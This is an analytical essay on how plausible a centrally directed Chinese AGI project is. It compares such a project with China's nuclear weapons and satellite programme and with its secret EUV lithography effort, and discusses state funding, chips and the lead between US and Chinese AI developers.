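# A nationally directed AI project in China: how plausible it is and how it would change the race between developers

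## What would count as a nationally directed AI project

In a nationally directed AI project, a government takes charge of building the most advanced AI, which competing companies would otherwise build. How plausible this is in China is hard to assess. Private companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI build most of the country's best models, but they work under a Communist Party that has run large technical programmes before. If the Party's leaders gathered the country's chips, researchers and money into one effort, American developers would face a different kind of competitor, and foreign governments might have a different negotiating partner.

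A "Beijing project" is a single effort, directed by China's central leadership, that pools chips, researchers and money to build the most advanced general AI. The name is an analogy with the Manhattan Project, the American programme of 1942 to 1946 that built the atomic bomb, and is not the title of any known Chinese programme. "General AI" here means artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean just "general-purpose AI", so an official who endorses it may have something much more modest in mind.

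*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) defines an AGI programme comparable to the Manhattan Project by its massive funding, very roughly ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, and its strategic urgency. The programme would not have to be at a single secret site. Computing needs less concentrated infrastructure than experimental physics, so a government could spread the work over many sites or quietly support private companies to do it. Including support for private companies makes the definition too loose for the Chinese case, because pooling resources and putting them under one command matter at least as much as money. If the state secretly paid five competing companies, it would spend heavily without creating a single effort, and the race between developers would go on much as before.

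### Degrees of state involvement

A government can move towards a nationally directed AI project in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers what would happen if Washington took increasingly direct control of American AI development, and allows for both a full "National Project" and softer versions. For China, four degrees of state direction are worth distinguishing.

The lightest form of state involvement is subsidy and planning, where the state sets goals and lowers costs. Chinese cities issue vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of what a company pays to rent compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, for training and running AI models. The company still decides what to train. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, first encouraged these vouchers nationally in December 2023, according to American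 Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*.

With shared infrastructure, the state builds or organises facilities that many developers use. In 2022 the NDRC launched a computing network, with eight planned hubs and ten clusters of data centres, to send computing work from coastal cities to western provinces where power is cheap. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes the network's purpose as pooling computing resources across public and private data centres. A merged project could use the network, but the developers who rent its machines still compete with each other.

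State direction of private companies goes further, in that officials influence what the companies work on and with whom, while the companies keep their owners and products. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) reports that Beijing has set up about two dozen "innovation consortia", which are led by companies the central government owns and have universities and private companies as core members. The fields it lists include industrial software, advanced materials and computing networks, but not large AI models.

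In a merged project, one authority runs all the work. China has done this before. In 1962 the Party set up a Central Special Commission to oversee every project in its programme for nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites, known as "two bombs, one satellite". Chinese scientists invoke the programme as Americans invoke the Manhattan Project. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* records that Zhu Songchun, who directs the state-backed institute, has likened its work to the programme in declarations to state bodies. But the institute works alongside dozens of other developers, so it is far from a merged project.

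Only a merged project is a Beijing project in the full sense. The cases that are hard to classify fall between a merged project and state direction, because a government could take over every important decision while leaving the company names in place.

### Five tests

Five tests help to place a given programme.

1. *A decision by the top leadership.* Xi Jinping and the Party's central bodies have chosen to do it. A ministry's plan or a laboratory director's speech is not enough.
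2. *One chain of command.* Some identifiable person or body can settle disputes between ministries, laboratories and companies about who does what.
3. *Pooled resources.* Chips, researchers and money move into the project from the organisations that held them, on a scale those organisations feel.
4. *A goal at the frontier of general AI.* Self-sufficiency in chips does not count, and neither does the spread of AI through factories and hospitals, however large the programme.
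5. *Rival domestic developers absorbed or subordinated.* The country's frontier developers, meaning those whose models are among the most capable in the world, join the project or work to its orders. If DeepSeek and Alibaba go on racing each other, the programme fails this test.

Outsiders can apply some of these tests more easily than others. A leadership can hide both a decision and a chain of command. The congressional leaders who gave the Manhattan Project almost unlimited funding in 1944 knew almost nothing about it. But Levin and Maas thought that a secret AGI programme would at least have started persistent rumours, given how open AI research was in 2020. Pooling and absorption should be harder to hide, because companies that had lost their chips and their best people would probably stop releasing competitive models, and their customers would notice within months.

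### How the Chinese state steers technology

The Party directs the government on technology. Xi and the Central Committee set priorities through Party congress reports and five-year plans, and central commissions below them make the ministries follow a common policy. The most relevant is the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in March 2023. According to its founding document, *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the commission determines national strategic tasks and major research projects, organises the national laboratories, and coordinates civilian with military technology. It replaced four older leading groups. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, emerged as its head in June 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Central Science and Technology Commission*.

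On paper, the commission could already order a Beijing project. Cheung sees it as an almost complete return to the centralised, Party-led apparatus of the Cold War. Whether it could run such a project day to day is less clear, because the same reform weakened its executive arm, the Ministry of Science and Technology. Naughton (2023) also expected the wider direction of policy to greatly harm Chinese science, because it subordinates research to security, cuts it off from foreign collaborators and makes narrower use of market incentives.

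The State Council, China's cabinet, supervises the ministries that turn Party goals into programmes and budgets. None of them has had sole charge of AI. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a fiercely competitive bureaucracy in which the lead agency has changed over time. The science ministry led after 2017, and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, led during the restrictive years from 2020 to 2022. After ChatGPT appeared, the regulator had to share the lead with the NDRC. Part of this history concerns regulation more than development, but it is still evidence that no single chain of command for AI was in place by mid-2025.

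DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) find in *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* that Beijing broadly intends to reserve upstream, capital-intensive and security-sensitive industries for state-owned companies and leave fast-moving fields, including AI, to private ones. The Party steers the private companies through regulation, its own presence inside them and small state holdings known as "golden shares". It can also punish them, as in the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, when regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and state entities acquired board seats at some technology companies. These powers are ample for stopping a company from doing something, but it is unclear whether they would be enough to make several companies build one model together.

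Much of the money flows through guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds that buy stakes in favoured industries. According to Singer and Sheehan, Chinese governments at various levels created an average of 238 new venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018. The national AI fund started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and provinces that want a share of such national capital usually have to commit their own. DiPippo and colleagues report serious weaknesses in the local funds, including corruption, short time horizons and rules that tie investments to a particular place. They doubt that tighter oversight will fix these problems, because the incentives are part of the funds' design. This system spreads capital widely, whereas a project directed from Beijing would have to concentrate it.

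The provinces, like the funds, disperse China's AI effort. Local officials win promotion by delivering visible results in the industries that Beijing favours, so they compete to offer subsidies. A standard computing voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, has offered as much as $1.1 million. In July 2025 Xi complained about the duplication, asking whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. His remark shows that he wanted more concentration and that the system was still far from providing it, eight years after AI became a national priority. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 is meant to curb these subsidy races by standardising rules and procurement across provinces.

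### The "new national system" and the state as platform

The Party calls its approach to concentrating resources on chosen technologies the "new national system" (新型举国体制), also translated as the "new whole-nation system". Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* dates its formal introduction to around 2019, when Chinese leaders feared exclusion from American-led supply chains, above all in semiconductors. The older, Mao-era system concentrated national resources by command. In the new version, the Party still picks the missions and assigns them to national laboratories, universities, state companies and private "champions" such as Huawei, but markets help allocate funding and talent. Xi told a leadership meeting, according to Zawya, that China should concentrate its efforts on major affairs and also rely on market mechanisms.

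Beijing credits the "new national system" with lunar landings, the Beidou navigation satellites and the C919 airliner. These precedents are only partly encouraging for a state AGI project, because a state can specify a lunar lander in advance and is its only customer. The system is a method that the Party applies to many technologies at once, so its existence does not show whether anyone has applied it to AGI.

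Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Why China's approach to scaling AI could determine who wins*, describe the Chinese state as the orchestrator of a platform, like Apple or Nvidia, and reject the idea that it plans AI from the top down. The state provides strategic direction, test zones, procurement and technical standards. Private companies then compete on this platform, often so hard that few of them make money, but the system as a whole gains lower costs and faster learning. Yang and Zhang's model case is solar panels, where many Chinese manufacturers are struggling but China controls more than 80 percent of the supply chain. The official slogan "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show", quoted by Yu (2026) in *China's Approach to AI*, describes the same division of roles.

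For AI models, the platform description fits the evidence better. RAND attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to innovation at private companies, helped by state support. The new national system is probably the more accurate account of chips and other upstream technologies, where state companies and designated champions dominate. The two accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to. The main question for a Beijing project is whether the leadership would start to manage AI models the way it manages chips. If competition between companies drives Chinese progress, merging them would remove that source of progress.

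Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that China has already tied frontier research and practical deployment into "a single, state-directed project of geoeconomic power". This may be right about official ambition, but it overstates how centrally people and chips are organised, since provinces still bid against each other and the leading developers still compete. In summer 2026, American Affairs judged that the central government had not yet decided on any one approach to AI and was indulging several.

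### A yardstick of scale

How much would a Beijing project cost? The usual benchmark comes from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, which found that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each took about 0.4 percent of US GDP in their peak year. China's GDP in 2025 was 140.19 trillion yuan, or $20.4 trillion, according to China Daily's *China's GDP surpasses 140t yuan for the first time* (2026). The same share comes to

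0.004 × 140.19 trillion ≈ 560 billion yuan a year,

or roughly $82 billion. Growth in 2026 has not changed the picture much. If the 4.6 percent that Global Times' *China's GDP expands 4.6% year-on-year in the first nine months of 2026* (2026) reported held for the full year, the figure would be nearer 590 billion at constant prices.

China could afford a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The annual cost would equal about a seventh of the 3.93 trillion yuan China spent on all research and development in 2025. It would be twice what the country spends on basic research (277.8 billion yuan) and more than nine times the initial capital of the national AI fund.

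The yardstick measures only political commitment. Large sums can go to AI without any merger. In January 2025, for example, the Bank of China announced plans for 1 trillion yuan of funding across the AI industry, nearly two years' worth at the Manhattan rate. Spending at that rate also would not guarantee a place at the frontier. In 2020, when no AI laboratory had even a multibillion-dollar annual budget, Levin and Maas treated $80 billion a year as effectively beyond private means. By 2025, RAND put the planned investment in a single American venture, OpenAI's Stargate, at $100 billion to $500 billion. American export controls (government limits on selling technology abroad) also restrict China's access to advanced chips, which are among the things a Chinese project would need most.

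The effect of a national project also depends on when it starts. Levin and Maas argue that even if the United States had spent 40 percent of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew how to divide the problem into pieces that engineers could work on in parallel. They thought AGI was most likely still at that stage in 2020, though they allowed that scaling up existing models might be enough. Progress since then has made the second possibility look much more likely, which strengthens the case that a government could speed up AGI development by spending more.

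In the Congressional Research Service comparison, Manhattan and Apollo each had one concrete goal and one customer, the government. American energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s had several goals and private customers, and observers generally regard it as less successful. Chinese AI policy currently looks more like the energy research, since it covers factories, hospitals, robots and exports. The leadership would have to narrow that policy to create a nationally directed project.

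### Who leads in late 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) contrasts three leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a changing group of dozens in China. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are among the strongest Chinese developers. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a widely used index of benchmarks, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the American lead has averaged seven months since 2023 and has ranged from four to fourteen. In the summer, the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Tom's Hardware suggests that tighter limits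 on chips and on copying American models could extend it to nine. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of only 3 percent in October, but it relied on a single benchmark, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Six to nine months is a reasonable working estimate of the lead.

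## The nuclear weapons and satellite programme, 1955 to 1970

China's leaders have run a project of this kind once before, the "Two Bombs, One Satellite" programme (两弹一星). Yu and Zheng explain in *冷战时代的中国如何造出“两弹一星”* (2015) that the "two bombs" were originally the atomic bomb and the missile, and that the phrase later included the hydrogen bomb too. China exploded an atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and a full-scale hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, and put a satellite into orbit on 24 April 1970. China was far poorer then than it is now, so anyone who thinks Beijing could build the most advanced AI by decree is likely to start from this case.

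### The decision, and Soviet help

Mao Zedong committed the Party to building an atomic bomb at a secret meeting of its Secretariat on 15 January 1955, after prospectors had found uranium in two provinces. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), which draws on Chinese and Russian archives, describes foreign help as very important to the project. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first tried to talk Mao out of the idea and offered only a small research reactor, but he changed his mind in 1957, when he needed Mao's support against rivals at home. That October, the Soviet Union agreed to supply industrial equipment for enriching uranium, along with a teaching model of an atomic bomb and its blueprints. A former Chinese vice-minister remembered more than 1,000 Soviet specialists in his ministry alone, while Russian sources give 640 for the whole nuclear programme.

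The Soviet Union withdrew its help in 1959 and 1960. In 1958 China had shelled the Taiwanese-held island of Jinmen without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to fear that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. In June 1959 the Soviet leadership told China by letter that it was withholding the model bomb. By late August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home. Of the 30 industrial projects Moscow had promised, only nine were complete, and China had to shut down another nine for lack of equipment and materials. Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal slowed the programme but came too late to stop it, and that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier aid. Chinese histories tend to emphasise the years of self-reliance after the withdrawal.

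### A commission that could command ministries

From November 1962 the programme answered to the Central Special Commission. Premier Zhou Enlai was its director, and the other members were seven vice premiers and seven ministers (Zhang 2024, *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*). Officials who might otherwise have competed for people and materials therefore sat on the body that allocated them, under Zhou, who outranked them all.

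Zhou ran it closely. A special telephone line linked his office to the test site, according to *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, ThePrint's extract from Taylor Fravel's history of Chinese military strategy. Zhou still referred the largest choices to Mao. In a letter of 21 September 1964, *周恩来关于核爆炸致毛泽东函*, he asked Mao for a quick decision on three options. China could test that autumn, wait until spring and test an air-dropped bomb at about the same time, or delay for strategic reasons until new bases and missile production were further along. Mao preferred to test early, reasoning that the bomb was meant to scare people. Zhou restricted knowledge of the date to eight people.

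The leadership could also take what the programme needed. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* quotes guidelines of July 1958 under which any other national project would "have to take second place". An order of April 1956, which Shen and Xia reproduce, assigned 3,222 new graduates to atomic work and told departments across the country to give up 1,895 officials and technicians and 5,055 workers, all by July, for a total of more than 10,000 people.

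Five years later, after the Soviet specialists had left, the leadership issued a second list. The Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure* (1961) transferred 86 senior scientists and engineers to the nuclear ministry, along with 14 factory directors, mine directors and Party secretaries. The coal ministry had to give up an experienced shaft-digging team, the electric power ministry a technical school, and the trade unions a sanatorium. The planners also had to hand over several instrument factories and tell others to fill the nuclear ministry's orders first.

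### The people and the price

Many of the leading scientists had trained abroad. Qian Xuesen, who headed missile research, came from the United States, and the physicist Cheng Kaijia had taken his doctorate in Edinburgh. The government struggled to move others out of universities. In January 1955 Zhou complained that it had long tried and failed to bring a physicist from Zhejiang University to Beijing, and said that it would now have to order the transfer.

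Weapons research began at an institute in Beijing and moved in about 1964 to Base 221, a closed site on the high plateau of Qinghai. The test range was at Lop Nur, in the Xinjiang desert. *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026) draws on an autobiographical novel by Shijie Wei, who joined the base as a 23-year-old physics graduate. Wei writes that physicists there earned several times as much as those outside and were supplied with rationed liquor, in return for isolation and secrecy. Staff lived in guarded, largely self-sufficient communities, and many of their children went into the same work.

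There is no good public figure for the programme's total cost or staff. Zhao reports that it took more than half of China's defence research and development budget between 1965 and 1979. The best indication of staffing is the growth of one institute, whose former head told Shen that it went from about 60 nuclear physicists in 1957 to 6,000 by late 1959. Neither number can be compared with the Manhattan yardstick, but the sacrifice was plainly greater than that yardstick suggests. Many officials opposed continuing such an expensive programme, and China kept spending lavishly on it through a famine that killed at least 30 million people.

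The system that had favoured the staff did not protect them during the Cultural Revolution. Between 1969 and 1971, political campaigners persecuted about 80 percent of the managers in the research and manufacturing complex and about 90 percent of its senior and mid-level scientists and technicians. The base's director, Wu Jilin, was among those who died.

### How the hydrogen bomb came so quickly

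China tested its first hydrogen bomb in December 1966, two years and two months after its first atomic explosion. None of the other first five nuclear powers did it faster. The Soviet Union had not shared the hydrogen bomb design, so this part of the programme, which Zhang reconstructs, is a better test of what Chinese organisation could do alone.

Liu Jie, the nuclear minister, started work on the hydrogen bomb before China had an atomic bomb. In December 1960 a separate group at the Institute of Atomic Energy began studying hydrogen bomb theory while the main weapons institute worked on the atomic device. The group grew to nearly 40 people. In January 1965 the ministry merged the two efforts, and in February it set a goal of testing a warhead in 1968 that would weigh about one tonne and have the force of a million tonnes of TNT.

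The designers' attempts then failed for months. They kept returning to a "layer-cake" bomb, which surrounds an atomic core with fusion fuel, although one of their leaders had already concluded that it could not become a true hydrogen bomb. In September 1965 more than 50 researchers moved to Shanghai to use a computer there, and worked in shifts around the clock for about 100 days. One programmer entered twenty times too much fuel and got an exciting but false result. The mistake led them to consider the density of the fuel, and the physicist Yu Min then worked out how an atomic explosion could compress it. By December a deputy minister had made Yu's scheme the main line of work and kept the older design as a backup. Yu later said that a slower decision would have coincided with the Cultural Revolution, which began a few months afterwards, and that China might then have missed the breakthrough.

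### Why it worked

The programme's engineers knew that what they were trying to build was possible, because other countries had already built it. Liu (2019), in *“两弹一星”工程中的后发优势与劣势分析及启示*, counts this among the advantages of coming late, because a follower is less likely to spend years on something impossible.

The state was also the programme's only customer, so the bomb did not have to sell in a market. Huang and Cheng (2015) point out in *“科技举国体制”的再审视* that under the system China borrowed from the Soviet Union, the state was the only investor in science and the only beneficiary. No Chinese company was developing a rival bomb, so the leadership could move people and factories into the programme without destroying a competitor that might have done better. Cheung adds that the leaders funded very few projects, and that an acute threat from abroad made mobilisation easy to justify in a bureaucracy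 that was otherwise badly fragmented.

The programme supports the idea that the Party can concentrate resources when it wants to. But much of the industrial base came from the Soviet Union, so the programme doesn't show that concentrating resources was enough to succeed.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A Chinese bomb that roughly matched the American weapon of 1945 was still well worth having in 1964, because it could deter an attack and Mao saw no point in competing with the superpowers' arsenals. AI models go out of date much faster. If a Chinese project set out to match the best American model of late 2026, its rivals would probably have better models by the time it succeeded. The leadership would also have no equivalent of a nuclear test to show that the project had met its goal.

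I think a model already built abroad proves at least that its level of capability can be reached, just as the American bomb did, and that AI developers can learn more from it than the Chinese bomb designers could from the American bomb. Zhang describes how the Chinese team borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 and found one sentence about a "brilliant idea" of Edward Teller's, which didn't explain what the idea was. A Chinese AI developer can read published research and query the American model itself.

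But the proof covers only what somebody has already built, so it helps a project catch up and gives little guidance on how to get ahead. It is also available to everyone, and private Chinese developers have used it to stay within months of the frontier without any merger. The case for a state project would be strongest if an American developer made a visible leap that private Chinese companies could not match.

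Expertise is a harder problem. In 1955 nearly every Chinese physicist worked for the state, and Zhou could settle a dispute over one of them with an order. The people who know how to train large models now work mostly for private companies, and moving their teams would disrupt their habits and tools more than moving a shaft-digging crew would disrupt its work. The state's record in computing is also discouraging. Bequelin (2026) recalls in *Shooting the Suns* that China's first private computer company, founded in 1984, quickly overtook state-led efforts to write software for Chinese characters.

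The weapons programme and an AI project both begin with a foreign supplier cutting China off from technology. Once the enrichment plant at Lanzhou worked, it could go on producing enriched uranium, and a small arsenal did not need much. Cheung notes that the original research of the Mao years hardly extended into production, and that output of strategic weapons stayed low. An AI project, by contrast, needs very large numbers of advanced chips, and newer ones every year or two. China is secretly trying to build its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, so that it no longer depends on foreign suppliers.

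The bomb had no commercial use, whereas AI earns money from millions of customers, who reward whichever company serves them best. A merged project would give up some of that revenue. It might keep some internal competition, as the hydrogen bomb designers did when they pursued two designs at once, but a ministry would choose the winner instead of customers.

The state's power to requisition resources is the part of the weapons programme that would carry over best to AI. Officials can find the chips in data centres, and an order giving one project first call on the country's computing would look much like the 1961 decision. Some Chinese scholars want more use of the old method, in which the state picks a leading scientist and supplies the team and the resources. Jia, Ying and Liu (2022), in *“点将配兵”与重大突破*, call this "appointing the general and assigning the troops". For major strategic projects,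 they would add it to newer methods such as "horse racing", in which several teams compete. They are writing about strategic technology in general, and AI would be an awkward place to start because several teams are already competing and do not belong to the state.

### How Xi and other officials use the history

The Party was slow to celebrate the programme. *How China learned to love the bomb*, in Engelsberg Ideas, dates the start of official celebration to 1999, when the leadership under Jiang Zemin created a medal for the programme's scientists. Since then, Zhao argues, official stories of patriotic sacrifice have crowded out the rest of the history, including the persecutions. A leader who relied on the official version could easily overestimate what mobilisation achieves by itself.

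Xi Jinping usually praises the method of concentrating strength on big undertakings. In June 2014 he told the national academies of science and engineering never to lose this "magic weapon", and he used the same image with leading scientists in 2016. In October 2015 he called for a "new national system" suited to a market economy, some years before its formal launch. *充分发挥新型举国体制优势* (2025), a commentary from the Party's main journal, Qiushi, includes the 2014 and 2015 statements and credits the older whole-nation system with Two Bombs, One Satellite, crewed spaceflight and high-speed rail. In February 2019, according to Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Xi described a landing on the far side of the moon as a practical example of the new system.

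Xi has applied the new system to AI as well. On 25 April 2025 he told a Politburo study session on AI to make full use of the system, Xinhua (2025) reported. This deserves some weight because it comes from the top leader and is about AI in particular. But it is far from announcing a new bomb programme, as he also asked for AI development to be "strongly oriented toward applications". The explicit comparison with the bomb programme comes from Zhu Songchun, who is less senior. There is a separate dispute about whether the leadership wants AGI at all.

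### The five tests

The programme clearly passes the test of a decision by the top leadership, and the date of that decision is known. It had a single chain of command only from November 1962, almost eight years later. Before that, a ministry and a small group of senior leaders ran it. Pooling is the easiest test to confirm, because the transfer orders survive.

The test of a frontier goal has to be adapted here, because the programme had nothing to do with AI. It aimed to acquire weapons that other countries already had. That was ambitious for China, but China was catching up, so the programme is weak evidence that the same methods would put a country in the lead.

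The programme offers hardly any evidence about absorbing rival developers. The closest case was the merger of January 1965, which moved a few dozen theorists from one state institute to another. A ministry that tried the same with DeepSeek and Alibaba would have to deal with owners, paying customers and researchers who could resign.

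## The drive for domestic chips and the secret lithography project

The bomb programme took place in an economy without private technology companies. China's current attempt to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, the tool that prints the finest circuits on chips, is a closer precedent for a Beijing project. The state runs the work in secret, and Huawei, a private company, coordinates it.

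### Why advanced chips need EUV

Lithography uses light to print a chip's patterns onto a silicon wafer, one layer at a time, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines typically use light of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and "immersion" versions sharpen the image with a film of water, as Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which can print harder patterns in fewer steps.

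EUV light is difficult to make and to steer. EUV machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into a plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius that gives off the light. Most materials absorb EUV, so the machines need extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker and charges about $250 million per machine. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working prototype in 2001 and that the technology took until 2019 to produce commercial chips (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025).

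A chipmaker without EUV can expose the same layer several times with a DUV machine. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, does this, but the method is prone to alignment errors, which cause defects. TrendForce (2025) relayed an estimate that SMIC's 5-nanometre wafers could cost up to 50 percent more than those of its Taiwanese rival TSMC, with only a third of the chips working.

Defects ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. If defects fall at random, the share of chips that work is roughly e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. If 70 percent of small chips work, only about 12 percent of chips with six times the area would, because 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12. AI chips for data centres are much larger than phone chips. After taking apart a Huawei phone processor, TechInsights concluded in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026)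 that SMIC's newest process was good enough for phones but not viable for data centres.

China cannot buy EUV lithography machines. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block their sale to China, and ASML says it has never sold one to a customer there. Dutch controls now also cover some advanced DUV machines.

### The laboratory in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished an EUV prototype early that year. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's is about the size of a school bus. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

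Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines. China had begun recruiting chip experts from abroad in 2019, and Reuters found policy documents that offered them signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000). Recently retired, Chinese-born ASML staff were prime targets because they knew the technology and faced fewer professional constraints. One recruit received an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues inside the compound who were also using aliases. Under the project's rules, no one outside was allowed to know what they were building or that they were there.

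About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they succeed. The project also salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer. A state optics institute in Changchun worked out how to bring the light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational. Optics are still the prototype's main weakness, because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

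Reuters relied heavily on anonymous sources. Asia Times noted that the Party-aligned Global Times attacked the story but did not deny that the laboratory existed. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) considers it highly likely that the team has generated EUV light, although the industry observers it consulted had seen no independent proof. It doubts that the salvaged parts include EUV-specific ones, since China has no spare EUV machine to strip. Lianhe Zaobao reported that in September 2026 Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, said openly that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no timetable. The programme's existence is therefore well supported, but many details of the laboratory come only from Reuters.

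The secrecy was good but incomplete. Some Chinese media were already reporting in March 2025 that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan, near Shenzhen. A secret AI project run similarly could probably hide its staff and methods much longer than it could hide its existence.

### A private company as coordinator

Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state research institutes with thousands of engineers. Ding Xuexiang, head of the Central Science and Technology Commission, oversees the effort, and state media identify him as running the wider semiconductor strategy. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress. Employees on Huawei's chip teams often sleep at work and may not go home during the week, and the company keeps the teams isolated from each other.

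The state has reason to give this job to a company, because a lithography machine has tens of thousands of parts and is useless until a chipmaker agrees to risk its production on it. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Financial Times that Huawei plays "a project management role" in the parallel effort to build DUV machines, according to TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. Huawei invests in makers of lenses and light sources and helps get their customers' machines into Chinese chip plants. American sanctions have cut Huawei off from foreign chipmakers, so it also has its own reason to want the machines.

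The arrangement has drawn opposition. American Affairs describes two camps in the industry, one around Huawei and the other around SMIC and the established toolmakers. Ding and the NDRC back Huawei, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supports a wider range of companies and worries that Huawei has too much influence. Under pressure from the central authorities, SMIC agreed to reserve most of its advanced capacity for Huawei's chips, and companies in Huawei's camp poached engineers from the rest of the industry. Ding's office was slow to assert itself over the ministries and became visibly more forceful only in 2026.

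### Progress in 2026

The clearest progress has come in the older DUV technology. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) reported that a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna, was making immersion machines. The company had taken in teams from the start-up Yuliangsheng and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), an older lithography company. It planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

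In September the Financial Times reported instead that Yuliangsheng was building its own machine with Huawei's support and expected to produce 12 by the end of the year. Nobody has publicly reconciled the two accounts. The newspaper's sources also said that Yuliangsheng's machine used Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. SMIC and other chipmakers were testing the domestic machines but still using ASML's for production.

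Nobody has reported a working chip from the Shenzhen EUV prototype. In the autumn, a start-up called Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source, without switching it on, and claimed an output of more than 15 watts. Commercial machines need roughly 500, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. The 15-watt figure may also overstate the usable light. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that the company measured the light at the plasma, whereas ASML measures it after the collecting mirror.

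Outside forecasts are much more pessimistic than the official target. Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc* (2026) reports that in September the bank UBS put Chinese lithography at the level ASML had reached in 2004 and considered EUV unfeasible within the next decade. In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, called the likelihood of major Chinese competition "pretty low", according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* (2026), though he has an obvious interest in reassuring shareholders. These forecasts conflict with the insiders' date less than they appear to, because UBS and Fouquet were judging whether China could make commercially useful machines, while the insiders were estimating when the prototype would print its first working chips. Chips in 2030 would come five years after the prototype. ASML took about 18 years to get from a prototype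 to commercial chips, but it had no finished machine to copy.

The prototype has not yet produced chips, so it does not prove that the project has succeeded. American Affairs explains that the light must still be kept stable and the mirrors protected from tin debris. The chipmaker also needs suitable light-sensitive coatings and nearly flawless masks, the templates that carry the circuit pattern. No Chinese supplier is known to have a production-proven, leading-edge machine for writing those masks. All these parts have to work together, and a failure in any one could delay production for years. So far the project has shown that the state can assemble people and keep them working in secret on a hard problem, but not that this produces a competitive machine.

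China's earlier experience with SMEE is a reason not to assume that it will. The country had relied on this one company for lithography. SMEE aimed to deliver a DUV machine for 28-nanometre chips in late 2022, but the first one reached SMIC about three years late.

### The Big Fund

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the "Big Fund", is a much broader attempt to build a chip industry. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The total, about 687 billion yuan, would fund a project at the Manhattan rate of 560 billion a year for about 15 months. The Big Fund has spread its money over more than a decade and many companies, an approach Bork calls a "scattergun strategy" in *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry*. The first round alone went into 75 projects at 23 companies,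 according to TrendForce.

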